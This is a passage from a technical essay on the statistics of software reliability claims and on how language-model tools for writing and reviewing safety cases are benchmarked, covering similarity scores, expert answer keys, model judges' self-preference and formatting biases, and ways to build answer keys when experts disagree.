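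The timing of the failure does matter, because a failure on the clamp's first demand would be strong evidence against a rate below 1 in 10,000. A regulator also wouldn't leave a known fault in a reactor just because the test results were still consistent with the claimed rate. Littlewood and Wright assume that engineers remove the fault, and they calculate how much more testing the system then needs. In their example, a system that fails on the 1,000th demand must then complete another 5,635 demands without a failure, which is more than the original test required. An accident can therefore be a good reason to change a system even if the claim about its failure rate was true.

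A failure-free record is very weak evidence for the strictest safety claims. Some aircraft equipment must have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that this would mean roughly a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. If the true rate were ten times as high, the fleet would still have better than a one in three chance of no failure, so an assessor could wrongly accept the claim and never learn of the mistake.

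Testing before use cannot supply the missing evidence for most systems of this kind. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear. They found an exception for systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly. If a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected testing time would be 16 days.

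Faster computers have since made much longer simulated tests possible, but a test with millions of outputs needs reference answers to check them against. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 2011 that such long tests raise doubts about the test equipment and about how to decide whether each output was correct.

People can draw stronger conclusions from a short failure-free record if they already have good reason to trust the system. Without such a reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), a system that has run for some time without failure has only a 50:50 chance of running for as long again. An observer who wants a 50:50 chance of a million hours without failure, but will test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe before testing that the system can meet that target. Two assessors with different initial beliefs could therefore disagree about the same failure-free record.

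All these calculations also assume that the chance of failure stays the same and that past demands resemble future ones. Daniels and Tudor think this is usually unjustified for software. They imagine a program that cannot handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. Similarly, thirty thousand infusions at a hospital that locks the concentration on its pumps would not test what happens when a nurse elsewhere enters the wrong one.

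Even a long and representative record would not show whether a safety argument was adequate. An argument may give excellent support for a true claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, and a patient may still suffer a failure. The flaws in the Nimrod's safety case were in the documents, and a careful reader could have found them before the fire. Haddon-Cave notes that without delays to the replacement aircraft, this Nimrod would probably have left service before September 2006. Its safety case might then never have been followed by an accident, though it would still have rated the same fire hazard "Tolerable".

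## How AI tools for safety documents are scored today

Researchers now use language models to write safety cases, look for defeaters and analyse hazards. To find out how good such a tool is, they need something to compare its output with, and they rarely have an answer that anyone has shown to be correct. Current evaluations use one of four substitutes:

| Substitute for a correct answer | What goes in | What researchers compare | What a high score does not show |
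|---|---|---|---|
| A published safety case | The system's name, often with a template and a description | The wording of the new argument and the published one | That either argument is adequate |
| An expert's list or labels | A claim to challenge, or a driving situation to rate | The tool's defeaters, hazards or ratings and the expert's | That the list is complete, or that other experts would give the same labels |
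| Expert ratings | A safety case and instructions for reviewing it | The tool's review and the expert's idea of a good one | That another expert would agree, or that the tool missed little |
| Another model's rating | The tool's output and a rubric, sometimes with an expert's text | The output and the rubric or text | That people would agree, or that the judge has no bias towards some kinds of writing |

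### Similarity to a published safety case

Early studies of machine-written safety cases mostly compared wording. *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation* (Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues, 2023) used two published safety cases as the correct answers. *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sivakumar, 2024) used three, and reported that GPT-4's versions were moderately accurate and highly similar in meaning.

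Odu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo on several systems, including a real design for an infusion pump. They scored each argument in three ways. One measure compares the texts character by character. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts the short runs of words they share, and cosine similarity is supposed to capture closeness in meaning. The scoring is automatic, so it involves no experts and produces no agreement figure. These were GPT-4o's median scores for the pump, where 1 is a perfect match:

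| What GPT-4o received | Character match | BLEU | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the request | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| A template for the argument | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| The template, facts about the pump, notes on GSN and an example | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.81 |

With the extra information, the pump's argument got much better by one measure and worse by another. The 0.81 is also less impressive than it looks, because GPT-4o filled in the template people had used to write the published case, using facts about the pump from the paper that describes that case. That is easier than arguing for the safety of a new pump.

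The scores also reveal little about how complete an argument is. The published case for an underwater vehicle had 24 elements, while one of GPT-4o's versions had 42 and one of GPT-4 Turbo's had 18. The GPT-4 Turbo version included only one of three parallel branches. The GPT-4o version included all three and developed two that were unfinished in the published case. Yet the models' median cosine similarities over five runs were almost the same, at 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.89 for GPT-4 Turbo.

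In the invented infusion pump example, one sub-claim is "No entry at the keypad can set a harmful dose". Suppose that this is the published wording, and that the scorer calculates cosine similarity from the words two sentences share:

| Generated claim | Words shared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses cannot program an overdose | 0 | 0 |
| Any entry at the keypad can set a harmful dose | 9 | 0.90 |

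The claim that scores 0 means nearly the same as the published one, and the claim that scores 0.90 contradicts it. A measure that represents meaning better would give the paraphrase a higher score, but it would still penalise a different argument. Suppose a tool writes the argument for the hospital that locks a single drug concentration into its pumps. The tool organises the argument by the steps of an infusion instead of the causes of an overdose, and includes the lock, with pharmacy records as evidence. This argument is valid, and it closes the gap that made the published one inadequate. Each of these changes would probably lower its score, while a word-for-word copy of the published argument would score 1 despite the gap.

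*Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, a 2026 paper on human-written and machine-written cases, treats each case as a graph to capture how its elements depend on each other. This method would reveal the missing branches in the underwater vehicle's case, but a difference in structure does not show which version is better.

Another recent study does not use a published case. In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) had a language model search a company's documents and write 70 assurance cases for a wildfire monitoring system, to help show compliance with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products. Of the 356 pieces of evidence in the cases, 307 (86%) referred to a source. Ikhwantri and colleagues state that this percentage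 measures traceability, not whether the evidence is correct or the case valid.

They also trained a small model to judge whether evidence supports a claim. It was right 88% of the time on a test set of at most 30 pairs. But they created its training examples of unsupported claims by pairing evidence with claims that had no direct link to it. A model could learn from such examples that the pump's keypad test does not support the claim about free flow. The real flaw is harder to detect, because the keypad test is relevant to the programming claim but not sufficient for it. The only expert was the product's owner, who looked at 60 of the model's decisions and rated the plausibility of the explanations at 3.06 on a five-point scale.

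### Agreement with an expert's list

Defeaters that an AI tool generates are usually scored against a list that people wrote. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Lutz and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to challenge claims from two assurance cases. The case for the Large Hadron Collider's protection system had 103 known defeaters. The case for a small drone's battery had 20, which one of the researchers had listed. Two of the researchers separately judged whether GPT-3.5 had fully matched, partly matched or missed each known defeater. It fully matched more than half and missed fewer than 15%.

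The two authors' kappa was 0.81, but they seem to have calculated it after discussing their decisions. Either way, it measures only their agreement about which defeaters matched. The match rate also leaves out everything else the model wrote, so a tool that raised hundreds of doubts about every claim could score very well.

The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 for more defeaters of the drone's battery claims and found five feasible ones that were not on the expert's list. One was that the drone might have to dodge attacking birds, which happens quite often. The expert's list therefore had at most 20 of the 25 feasible defeaters now known. A scorer who treated the list as complete would have marked all five new defeaters as mistakes.

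*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test of hazard analysis and uses newer models. Its 3,000 cases come from industrial car projects, and all concern a vehicle that produces drive force when it should not. Nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, had to describe the hazard in each situation and rate its severity, exposure and controllability, which determine its ASIL. The reference ratings came from engineers' workshops. Two safety engineers then reviewed every case independently and agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior engineer settled the rest.

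That is far better agreement than in the driverless pod workshop, where groups of experts often gave the same event different levels. But the SAFARI reviewers were checking existing annotations, and two engineers may both accept a reasonable rating that neither would have chosen alone. The 90% figure is also raw agreement, and it covers written descriptions as well as ratings.

The models did badly on the ratings. The best macro-F1 score for ASIL was 0.261, where 1 is perfect and rare levels count as much as common ones. A program that applied a few simple rules scored 0.171, higher than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

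It is hard to tell how much of this is due to model error. In one example, a car slows from 40 km/h at a junction while a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 metres ahead. The experts rated severity S3, exposure E4 and controllability C1, which gives level B. A model's output had the same severity and exposure ratings but put controllability at C3, which gives level D. Wu and colleagues say the model failed to account for the time the driver had to react, and they may be right. But C1 means that at least 99% of people could usually avoid the harm, and expert groups in the pod workshop also differed by two levels. It would help to compare the models' scores with those of a new team of engineers given only the same information.

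A list can also come from the people who built the tool. Tetteh and colleagues had their hazard analysis program analyse its own design, then used a word search to see how many of their 29 safety principles the analysis covered. Two recent Claude models together covered 26. A match shows only that certain words appear in the text. In a separate experiment, stronger safety instructions did not reliably raise coverage, and an early jump to full coverage disappeared when the researchers repeated the test under fixed settings.

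### Expert ratings of machine-written reviews

When no list exists, researchers can ask an expert to read the output and score it. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) did this for reviews of assurance cases. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each reviewed four published cases, for a lane management system, a self-driving car's trajectory prediction, an infusion pump and a messaging server.

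The models applied one criterion at a time from Kelly's four stages of review. The first kind of prompt gave only background and the criterion, the second added step-by-step instructions, and the third also included an example of a human review. Five runs of each combination produced 960 reviews.

Yu and colleagues state that there is no public ground truth for such reviews. Two assessors therefore rated a random sample separately and met several times to agree on guidelines. One of them then rated all 960 reviews for informativeness, coherence (mainly the absence of invented content) and usefulness. The paper reports no figure for agreement between the two assessors. These are the averages over all three qualities and all four criteria, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5:

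| Model | Background and criterion only | With steps | With steps and an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.33 | 2.49 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 2.02 | 1.95 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.58 | 2.53 |

The models also gave each assurance case a mark from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). Agreement between the models on individual marks was close to chance. Of the 12 values of Fleiss' kappa, one for each combination of criterion and prompt type, nine were negative and the highest was 0.145. This disagreement is not visible in the models' average marks, which were all between 2.5 and 3.75 and seemed to show agreement that the cases were of moderate quality.

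These kappas may exaggerate the disagreement, because Fleiss' kappa treats a 2 and a 3 as being as far apart as a 1 and a 5, and it falls when one model is stricter than another, as DeepSeek-R1 usually was. Even so, the marks are no evidence that the models could tell a better assurance case from a worse one, since a model that gave every document a 3 would also rate their quality as moderate.

Anyone with the assurance case can check some of the study's conclusions without relying on the assessor's judgment. The published pump case uses several labels twice. For example, G3 labels both the goal that overinfusion is mitigated, which has nothing beneath it, and the goal that underinfusion is mitigated, which does have support. DeepSeek-R1 correctly flagged the overinfusion goal as having no evidence, while Gemini 2.0 Flash wrongly flagged both. GPT-4.1 listed all five duplicated labels in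 one review, but every model sometimes missed duplicates.

Odu and colleagues had used this same published pump case as a correct answer. A model that supplied the missing argument about overinfusion, the danger that the pump delivers an overdose, would have produced an answer further from the reference.

The benefit of step-by-step instructions is probably real too. Every model improved by at least 0.7 points, and the assessor's general strictness affects all the prompts equally. But the improvement may be partly due to format, since the steps told the models to describe each issue and suggest a repair, which would make almost any review look more informative.

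The ranking of the models is much less secure. DeepSeek-R1 beat GPT-4.1 by only 0.15 to 0.24 points, and another assessor might well have preferred GPT-4.1. Two experts who scored how informative defeaters were had agreed little better than chance on part of the task. The ratings also don't measure what share of the flaws the models found, because nobody knows how many there were. Newer models have superseded all four, so these scores are mainly of historical interest.

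Rohlinger and colleagues tried to replace such ratings with a program. They trained it mainly on defeaters that two experts had scored alike, then tested it on those the experts had scored differently. They report an average F1 of 0.84 and conclude that the program reduces subjectivity.

The F1 appears to count a score as correct if it matches either expert's, so if one expert gives a defeater a 1 and the other gives it a 2, both scores are correct. The published totals and kappa imply that a program that gave a 2 to every "why" explanation in the cruise control test would match at least one expert on 40 of the 42. The actual program gave a 2 to 40 of the 42 explanations. Its kappa was −0.09 with one expert and 0.10 with the other, so its scores had almost no relation to which explanations either expert preferred.

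### Another model as the judge

Experts are expensive, so many researchers have a language model do the scoring. In SAFARI, Qwen3.6-Max compared each hazard description with the experts' version and scored it on a rubric. On 180 outputs, its scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.95 with those of certified engineers. A high correlation means that the model and the engineers ranked the outputs similarly, but not that they were equally strict or that the experts' version was the best description.

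In one example from the paper, a car is travelling at 40 km/h on an urban road, 33 metres behind a slower car. The experts' description places this on a downhill road. A model wrote that the car accelerates on a straight road and hits the one in front, and Wu and colleagues fault it for omitting details of the road and the distance. The situation as printed gives the distance but does not mention a hill. If the model's input did not mention one either, the model lost credit for omitting a detail it was not given. Such penalties could matter a lot, because the best average score for describing the hazardous event was only 0.20 out of 1.

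Model judges also tend to prefer their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told who wrote them. The researchers compared the rank each answer received from its own model with the average rank it received from the other seven. Because both ranks are for the same answer, a model does not appear biased just because it writes well.

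All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The preference remained when the researchers removed the rubric, and it weakened only slightly when they revealed the names. In longer consultations with simulated patients, it was between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

These were medical answers, and nobody has shown that the effect is the same size for safety arguments. But a model that leaves the wrongly entered drug concentration out of the pump's argument may also overlook the gap when it reviews that argument. Using a different model from the same company may not be enough, because *Who Judges Matters*, a 2026 study of preferences within model families, cites evidence that judges favour related models even when they follow a rubric.

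Wu and colleagues checked for this problem because two of the models they tested were also from the Qwen family. Both Qwen3.6-Max and GPT-5.5 scored these two models' outputs, and the judges' correlations with the engineers differed by at most 0.027. However, this check would miss a uniform bias. If Qwen3.6-Max had added half a point to every Qwen output, its correlation with the engineers on those outputs would not have changed, but the Qwen models would have gained an advantage over the other seven.

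Formatting also affects which answers models choose. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with formatting such as headings and lists. The bias score, which is the share of choices for the formatted version minus the share for the plain one, was between 0.40 and 0.76 for four of the models and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for those four models.

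A preference for length was less consistent. Three models favoured longer answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter ones. All five models are from 2025 or earlier, so newer judges may behave differently. Ansari and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers paired long medical answers with unrelated questions, and the answers still received high scores. Safety cases are long and highly structured, and a language model can easily add length and structure without improving the argument.

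Some researchers therefore give model judges a minor role. Tetteh and colleagues used one only to cross-check their word search, and the two methods agreed with a kappa of 0.39.

### Why a weakly scored tool can still be useful

A reviewer can check a flaw that a tool proposes without having a full list of flaws. If a model suggests that a user might enter the wrong drug concentration, an engineer can test that on the pump, regardless of the model's benchmark score or whether any expert had already thought of the problem. Likewise, the drone's designers could consider the risk of bird attacks without knowing what share of all defeaters GPT-3.5 had found.

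The important measure is then how much time people spend checking suggestions for each real flaw they find. In the earlier test of GPT-4, the developers of two assurance cases confirmed about a quarter of the 171 defeaters it suggested. If each took ten minutes to check, which is a guess, the developers would have spent about 40 minutes for every one they confirmed. That could be time well spent on a particle accelerator but a nuisance for a simple device. Newer models may do better, and a project can measure this by counting the suggestions its engineers confirm.

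The engineers still have to check properly and keep looking for flaws themselves. Yu and colleagues warn that people may rely too much on machine-written reviews. A review that finds nothing is particularly weak evidence, because it gives people nothing to check and nobody knows how often the tool misses a serious flaw.

The same problem makes automated risk ratings more dangerous than automated criticism, because an engineer who accepts a mistaken rating of QM, the lowest level, may never look at that hazard again, while a mistaken defeater wastes only a few minutes. When Wu and colleagues asked models to write out their reasoning first, the models gave QM to 39% of the hazards that experts had rated C, up from 11% without that request.

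## How to build an answer key when experts disagree

Nearly all AI tools' scores for safety documents depend at some point on an expert's labels. If two experts disagree on some labels, even a perfect tool would not get full marks from both. When there are only two possible answers, a short calculation can roughly estimate the best score such a tool could get.

### The score a perfect tool would get

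Suppose a benchmark shows pairs of safety arguments and asks which of the two is stronger. In every pair one argument really is stronger, and each expert picks it with probability q, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right, which has probability q², or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − q)²:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Solving this for q gives:

q = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

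If the experts agree on 77% of the pairs, the square root is √0.54, or 0.735, and q is about 0.87. A perfect tool always picks the stronger argument, so it matches an expert's label whenever the expert is right, which is about 87% of the time. A scorer would count the other 13% or so against the tool, even though they are mistakes in the answer key.

| Agreement between two experts | Score of a perfect tool against one expert's labels |
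|---|---|
| 53% | 62% |
| 68% | 80% |
| 77% | 87% |
| 90% | 95% |

A second expert would score only 77% against the same labels, so a tool can outscore an expert and still be far from 100%. A tool that was right 94% of the time would score about 82%. A score well above 87% would be a little suspicious, because the tool would have to reproduce the expert's mistakes.

The calculation assumes that the experts are equally accurate. If they are not, 77% agreement fits many combinations of accuracy levels. Labels that are right 95% of the time and checkers who are right 80% of the time would produce it, and so would the reverse. Depending on who wrote the key, a perfect tool could score anywhere from 77% to 100%.

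It also assumes all the pairs are equally hard. Suppose instead that 54% are obvious and each expert tosses a coin for the rest. The experts would again agree on 77%, but a perfect tool would now score 77%, the same as an expert.

Mistakes that the experts share lower a perfect tool's score without lowering agreement between the experts. If, on one pair in ten, the experts lean towards the weaker argument as strongly as they lean towards the stronger one elsewhere, agreement stays at 77% but the perfect tool's score drops to 79%. In the extreme case, experts who were wrong 87% of the time would agree with each other as often as experts who were right 87% of the time.

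The biggest assumption is that one argument really is stronger. If neither is, the formula still works, but q becomes the share of experts who prefer the more popular argument. A tool that always predicted the popular choice would score 87%. The score alone cannot show whether a tool can identify the stronger argument or only predict which one experts prefer.

### Ten researchers and 135 research proposals

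The 77% comes from a real benchmark, published in August in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026). It tests whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Such proposals pose the same problem as safety arguments, since nobody can look up which of two proposals is better.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored them from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (the level of a full-time researcher) and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Four researchers worked on each question. They first scored the proposals alone, then discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. The schedule allowed about six minutes per proposal for reading and scoring, and four for discussion.

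The two pairs working on a question did not talk to each other, which is the most useful feature of the design. People who have just spent an hour persuading each other will probably agree more afterwards, whether or not they are right. Baig and colleagues instead compared each researcher's preferences with those of the pair that had not been in the room:

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
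|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All levels | 53% | 49% |

When judgements at all confidence levels are counted, discussion did not bring separate pairs closer together. Agreement fell from 53% to 49%, a change small enough to be chance, and both figures are about what coin tosses would give. Agreement rose only for judgements in which the researcher was strongly confident. The paper's headline rise from 53% to 68% therefore combines the effect of discussion with the effect of leaving out less confident judgements.

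Discussion may have helped mainly by showing researchers which of their opinions deserved confidence. Replacing a strongly confident researcher's scores with the average of both partners' earlier scores gave only 57%, so the conversation seems to have added something beyond averaging. But the 68% is based on 65 comparisons and could easily be off by ten points in either direction.

Recordings of the discussions give some idea of why the researchers disagreed. A language model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17% someone had misread the proposal, in 6% the text confused both researchers, and in 9% someone did not know about earlier work. Better reading or better information could settle these. Another 23% came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would carry over to new cases. These questions have answers, but finding them would take research.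 In 21% the researchers gave different weights to importance, novelty and practicality, so which proposal is better depends on the weights. The rest were mostly a mixture of other reasons.

### From all the judgements to 92 pairs

Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances, which reduced the benchmark to 92 pairs. The reference answer for each pair is the researcher's preference.

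The 77% agreement estimate covers 85 of the 92 pairs, because the other seven produced ties. In most pairs the two proposals answered different questions, and often no single researcher from outside the discussion had scored both. Baig and colleagues took one outside researcher's score for each proposal and compared the two, even if they came from different people. Among pairs where one outside researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but there were only 50 such pairs.

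The estimate also depends on which pairs the cap removes. Choosing them at random gave agreement between 70% and 82%, which would put a perfect tool's score between 82% and 90%. That range assumes that the labels and the checkers are equally accurate, which fits this benchmark poorly because the labels come from strongly confident researchers, while the checkers could have any level of confidence. If the labels are more accurate, a perfect tool would score higher than the formula gives. Baig and colleagues also chose the filters after seeing how they affected agreement in the same data, so new researchers might agree with the labels a little less.

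The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. If the key is 87% accurate and the model's mistakes are unrelated to the researchers', it was right on about 64% of the pairs. This may be luck, because if all 19 models had guessed independently, the best score would have reached 60% roughly half the time. But Fable 5 scored 48% when it did little reasoning and 60% when it did the most, which is some evidence of real ability.

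Seven of the 19 models scored below 50%, and the lowest score was 41%. A model that guessed on all 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so a score slightly below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that a model has reversed the researchers' preferences.

Some of the models' failures came from not following the task's instructions rather than from poor judgment about research. The instructions told both people and models to ignore how well a proposal answered the question it was written for. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, models still tended to judge proposals by how well they answered it. Five leading models did an average of 17 percentage points better on these pairs when they could not see the question.

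### What filtering gains and what it discards

Filtering makes a benchmark much more sensitive. At 53% agreement, a perfect tool would score 62%, only 12 points better than a guesser. At 77% agreement, it would lead by 37 points, three times as much. The number of pairs needed to detect a lead falls with the square of the lead, so 92 filtered pairs can detect what would otherwise take roughly nine times as many unfiltered ones.

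Keeping only the items on which two experts agree can also make the labels more accurate. If each expert is independently right 87% of the time, they agree on 77% of the items and are both wrong on just under 2%, so about 98% of the remaining labels are correct. But if the experts tend to make the same mistakes, those mistakes stay in the key, and checking for disagreement won't find them.

A filtered benchmark covers only part of the task. In Baig and colleagues' data, strongly confident judgements after discussion accounted for 65 of the 353 comparisons between separate pairs (18%), and 85 of the 135 proposals do not appear in the benchmark. In the remaining pairs, somebody saw a large difference in quality and felt sure about it, so a model's score on them gives little information to a researcher choosing between two decent proposals.

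The filter also changed whose opinions count. Before the cap, one researcher supplied 110 of the 166 labels. In the final benchmark, that person still supplied 38 of 92, and four of the ten researchers supplied none. A model that learned this person's taste would have a considerable advantage. Confidence depends partly on temperament, so selecting for it can favor the most self-assured people on the panel.

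A label given with strong confidence can still be a minority view. On 16 of the 85 pairs with a usable comparison, most of the outside scores favoured the other proposal. Fable 5 matched the label on 56% of these 16 pairs, compared with 64% of the 63 pairs where most of the outside scores supported the label. If the outside researchers were right about the 16 pairs, a better model would score lower on them.

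Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *SoundnessBench*, a much larger benchmark with a stricter filter. They kept 1,099 of the 35,209 papers they started with, or about 3%, all submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. The reviewers of each paper had to be reasonably confident and give similar scores for soundness. Papers with an average score of at least 3 out of 4 count as sound, those with at most 2 count as unsound, and Ho and colleagues removed the rest. They then extracted each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan, left out the results, and asked 12 models whether the plan was sound.

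On the clear cases, the models approved an average of 74% of the unsound proposals when given an ordinary prompt. When Ho and colleagues told them to reject anything that was not clearly strong, they approved only 20% of the unsound proposals, but the share of sound proposals they recognised fell from 92% to 36%. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal. A developer could not plausibly blame these results on a few borderline labels.

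But the reviewers had seen the whole paper, including the results, so some of them may have marked down a reasonable plan because the experiment turned out badly. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The models approved 65% of the proposals these researchers judged unsound. The new labels fit the task better, but each proposal had only one such judge, so there is no measure of how far the judges would have agreed.

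For safety arguments, the cases that a consensus filter discards may be the ones that matter most. Most assessors would probably reject an infusion pump argument with no test results. An argument that overlooks the possibility of someone entering the wrong drug concentration is more dangerous because it looks complete. If half the panel missed the problem, the filter would remove the argument from the benchmark, and if nearly everyone missed it, the filter would keep the argument and label it adequate.

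### Training on the labels experts share

Filtered labels can also train a tool. Rohlinger and colleagues built a program to score defeaters and trained it on 74 on which the two experts had mostly agreed, 32 for cruise control and 42 for the Large Hadron Collider. They tested it on the other 92. This is reasonable because a program that learns only from shared judgements might avoid picking up one expert's habits.

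The reported F1 of 0.84 covers only those 92 defeaters, where the experts had usually disagreed about at least one of the two parts the program scored. It does not measure how well the program does on defeaters that the experts agreed on, because nearly all of those were in the training set. The program's score also counted as correct if it matched either expert's, and neither expert gave a 0 for "what" or "why" in the test set. So wherever they differed, one gave a 1 and the other a 2, and any program that never gives a 0 would match one of them, even if it picked between 1 and 2 at random. Against one expert at a time, the same program's F1 was between 0.43 and 0.69.

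In the training labels, the two experts agreed on the "why" part of the cruise control defeaters no more often than expected by chance. If those matches were mostly coincidence, the labels they shared are no more trustworthy than the ones they disputed. Filtering by agreement improves labels only when experts agree more often than chance.

A better test would hold back some of the agreed defeaters from training and check whether the program gives them the agreed score. A new expert could label the disputed ones, providing labels that neither the program nor the first two experts had seen. Holding some back would shrink an already small training set, so the researchers would probably need to collect more defeaters first.

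### Settling disputes

In adjudication, two experts label every item separately and a third decides the ones they disagree on. Similarly, a senior engineer settled about 10% of the annotations in the SAFARI benchmark. The hard cases stay in the benchmark, and the adjudicator reviews only a small part of it.

If all three experts are independently right 87% of the time, the final labels are right about 95% of the time. Labels are 98% correct where the first two experts agreed, but only 87% correct where they disagreed, because the adjudicator alone decides those. A tool's score on the disputed items is therefore less reliable, and a benchmark can easily report it separately.

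Adjudication works best for slips and missing information. If one engineer overlooked the speed of the car, the adjudicator can point it out. But if the engineers have different thresholds for acceptable risk, the adjudicator can only choose one, and the key will look as if the question had a single answer. If the adjudicator wrote a short reason for each decision, users of the benchmark could tell these cases apart.

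Structured elicitation is meant to improve the experts' answers before anyone combines them. In the Delphi method, experts revise their private answers after seeing a summary of the group's answers, usually without meeting. Barrett and colleagues imitated this method with copies of a language model. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a discussion between two private rounds, and Baig and colleagues describe their procedure as similar to it. For the pump, each expert might estimate how often nurses enter the wrong concentration. The experts would then compare their reasons, and one might mention incident reports that the others had not read. Each would revise the estimate alone, and the organisers would average the results.

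Experts may converge for bad reasons, such as deference to a senior colleague. Learning and deference would both narrow the spread of judgements after the second round, so the spread alone can't distinguish them. A good safeguard is to run two separate groups and compare their judgements, as Baig and colleagues did. In their study, researchers talked through their differences, yet judgements from separate pairs were no closer overall than before.

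### Keeping more than one answer

Some benchmarks could avoid choosing between experts by keeping all their answers. Suppose five engineers rate the severity of the concentration error, and three choose S3 while two choose S2. The tool then gives a probability for each class, and the scorer compares these probabilities with each engineer's answer in turn. One common rule adds up the squared differences, so 0 is a perfect score and 2 is the worst:

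| Tool's answer | Average penalty over the five engineers |
|---|---|
| 60% S3, 40% S2 | 0.48 |
| 100% S3 | 0.80 |
| 100% S2 | 1.20 |
| 100% S1 | 2.00 |

A tool scores best by reproducing the engineers' split and worst by confidently giving an answer that none of them gave. This scoring is fairer than marking S2 wrong when two of five competent engineers chose it. It also rewards a tool for recognising that a case is contentious, which a human assessor would want to know.

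But the method measures how well a tool predicts experts' choices. If the two engineers who chose S2 had misread the description, the best-scoring tool would still give their mistake a 40% probability. Resolving misreadings before setting the spread would help with this. If one engineer knew something that the other four did not, a tool that found the right answer would score badly. Estimating the spread also takes many experts, because three out of five choosing S3 is consistent with anything from 15% to 95% of all engineers choosing it.

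A simpler rule accepts any answer from a set, as the MAFALDA collection of fallacies does when several names for a fallacy are defensible. For the pump, a benchmark might accept both S2 and S3. This rule suits cases where the differences between answers have little effect, or where each answer is correct under a different reading of the claim. In the second case, the benchmark could also require the tool to state which reading it used. A scorer can check "adequate if the limit is one overdose in 10,000 infusions", but may not be able to check "adequate" alone.

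Accepting a large set of answers makes guessing easy, and the defeater classifier shows how easy. If a scale has three grades and the scorer accepts two of them, a random guess is right 67% of the time, and a tool that has learned to avoid a grade nobody uses can be right every time. The benchmark should therefore report the score that guessing would get under the same rule. Experts should also have to defend each answer before it enters the set, or the set will grow to include every mistake.

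### Planting known flaws

All these designs start with expert opinion, but for some questions researchers can avoid that by putting a flaw into a document themselves. In the pump's argument, they might replace the flow test with one from an older software version, delete a sub-claim, or change the context from surgical wards to home use without changing the evidence. Because they know what they changed, they don't need experts to vote on what the flaw is. Ho and colleagues inserted methodological flaws into proposals as an additional check on their models.

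Suppose researchers plant 10 flaws in a safety case, and a tool reports 14 flaws, 8 of which are among the planted ones. Recall, the share of planted flaws that the tool found, is 8 / 10 = 80%. Precision is the share of the tool's reports that are real flaws, and it depends on the other six:

| Real flaws among the other six reports | Precision |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 / 14 = 57% |
| 3 | 11 / 14 = 79% |
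| 6 | 14 / 14 = 100% |

The original safety case almost certainly had some flaws before anyone planted more. Counting the six reports that match no planted flaw as false alarms would lower the tool's score for finding those original flaws, so experts have to judge each report. This is probably easier than searching the document unaided. The experts should not know which reports came from a tool, and it would help to mix in some objections known to be wrong, to check whether the experts accept everything.

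Ten flaws is also a very small sample. If the tool finds 8 of them, its true recall on flaws of this kind could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

The planted flaws also allow an estimate of how many original flaws the tool missed. If three of the six extra reports are real, and the tool finds original flaws as easily as planted ones, then the safety case had about 3 / 0.8, or roughly four, original flaws, and the tool missed about one. This is the same reasoning as capture-recapture, and it has the same weakness, which is that the two groups may not be equally easy to find. People plant flaws they can think of, while the original ones survived because the authors did not notice them. A high recall on planted flaws is therefore best read as an upper limit on recall for original ones.

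A careless edit can make the planted flaw even easier to find. If the number of pumps tested is 60 in the summary but 16 in the altered section, a tool may flag the mismatch without analyzing why the number matters. The researchers need to change every passage that mentions the test. They should also run the tool on the unaltered document. If it flags the same problem in both versions, it has not detected the planted flaw.

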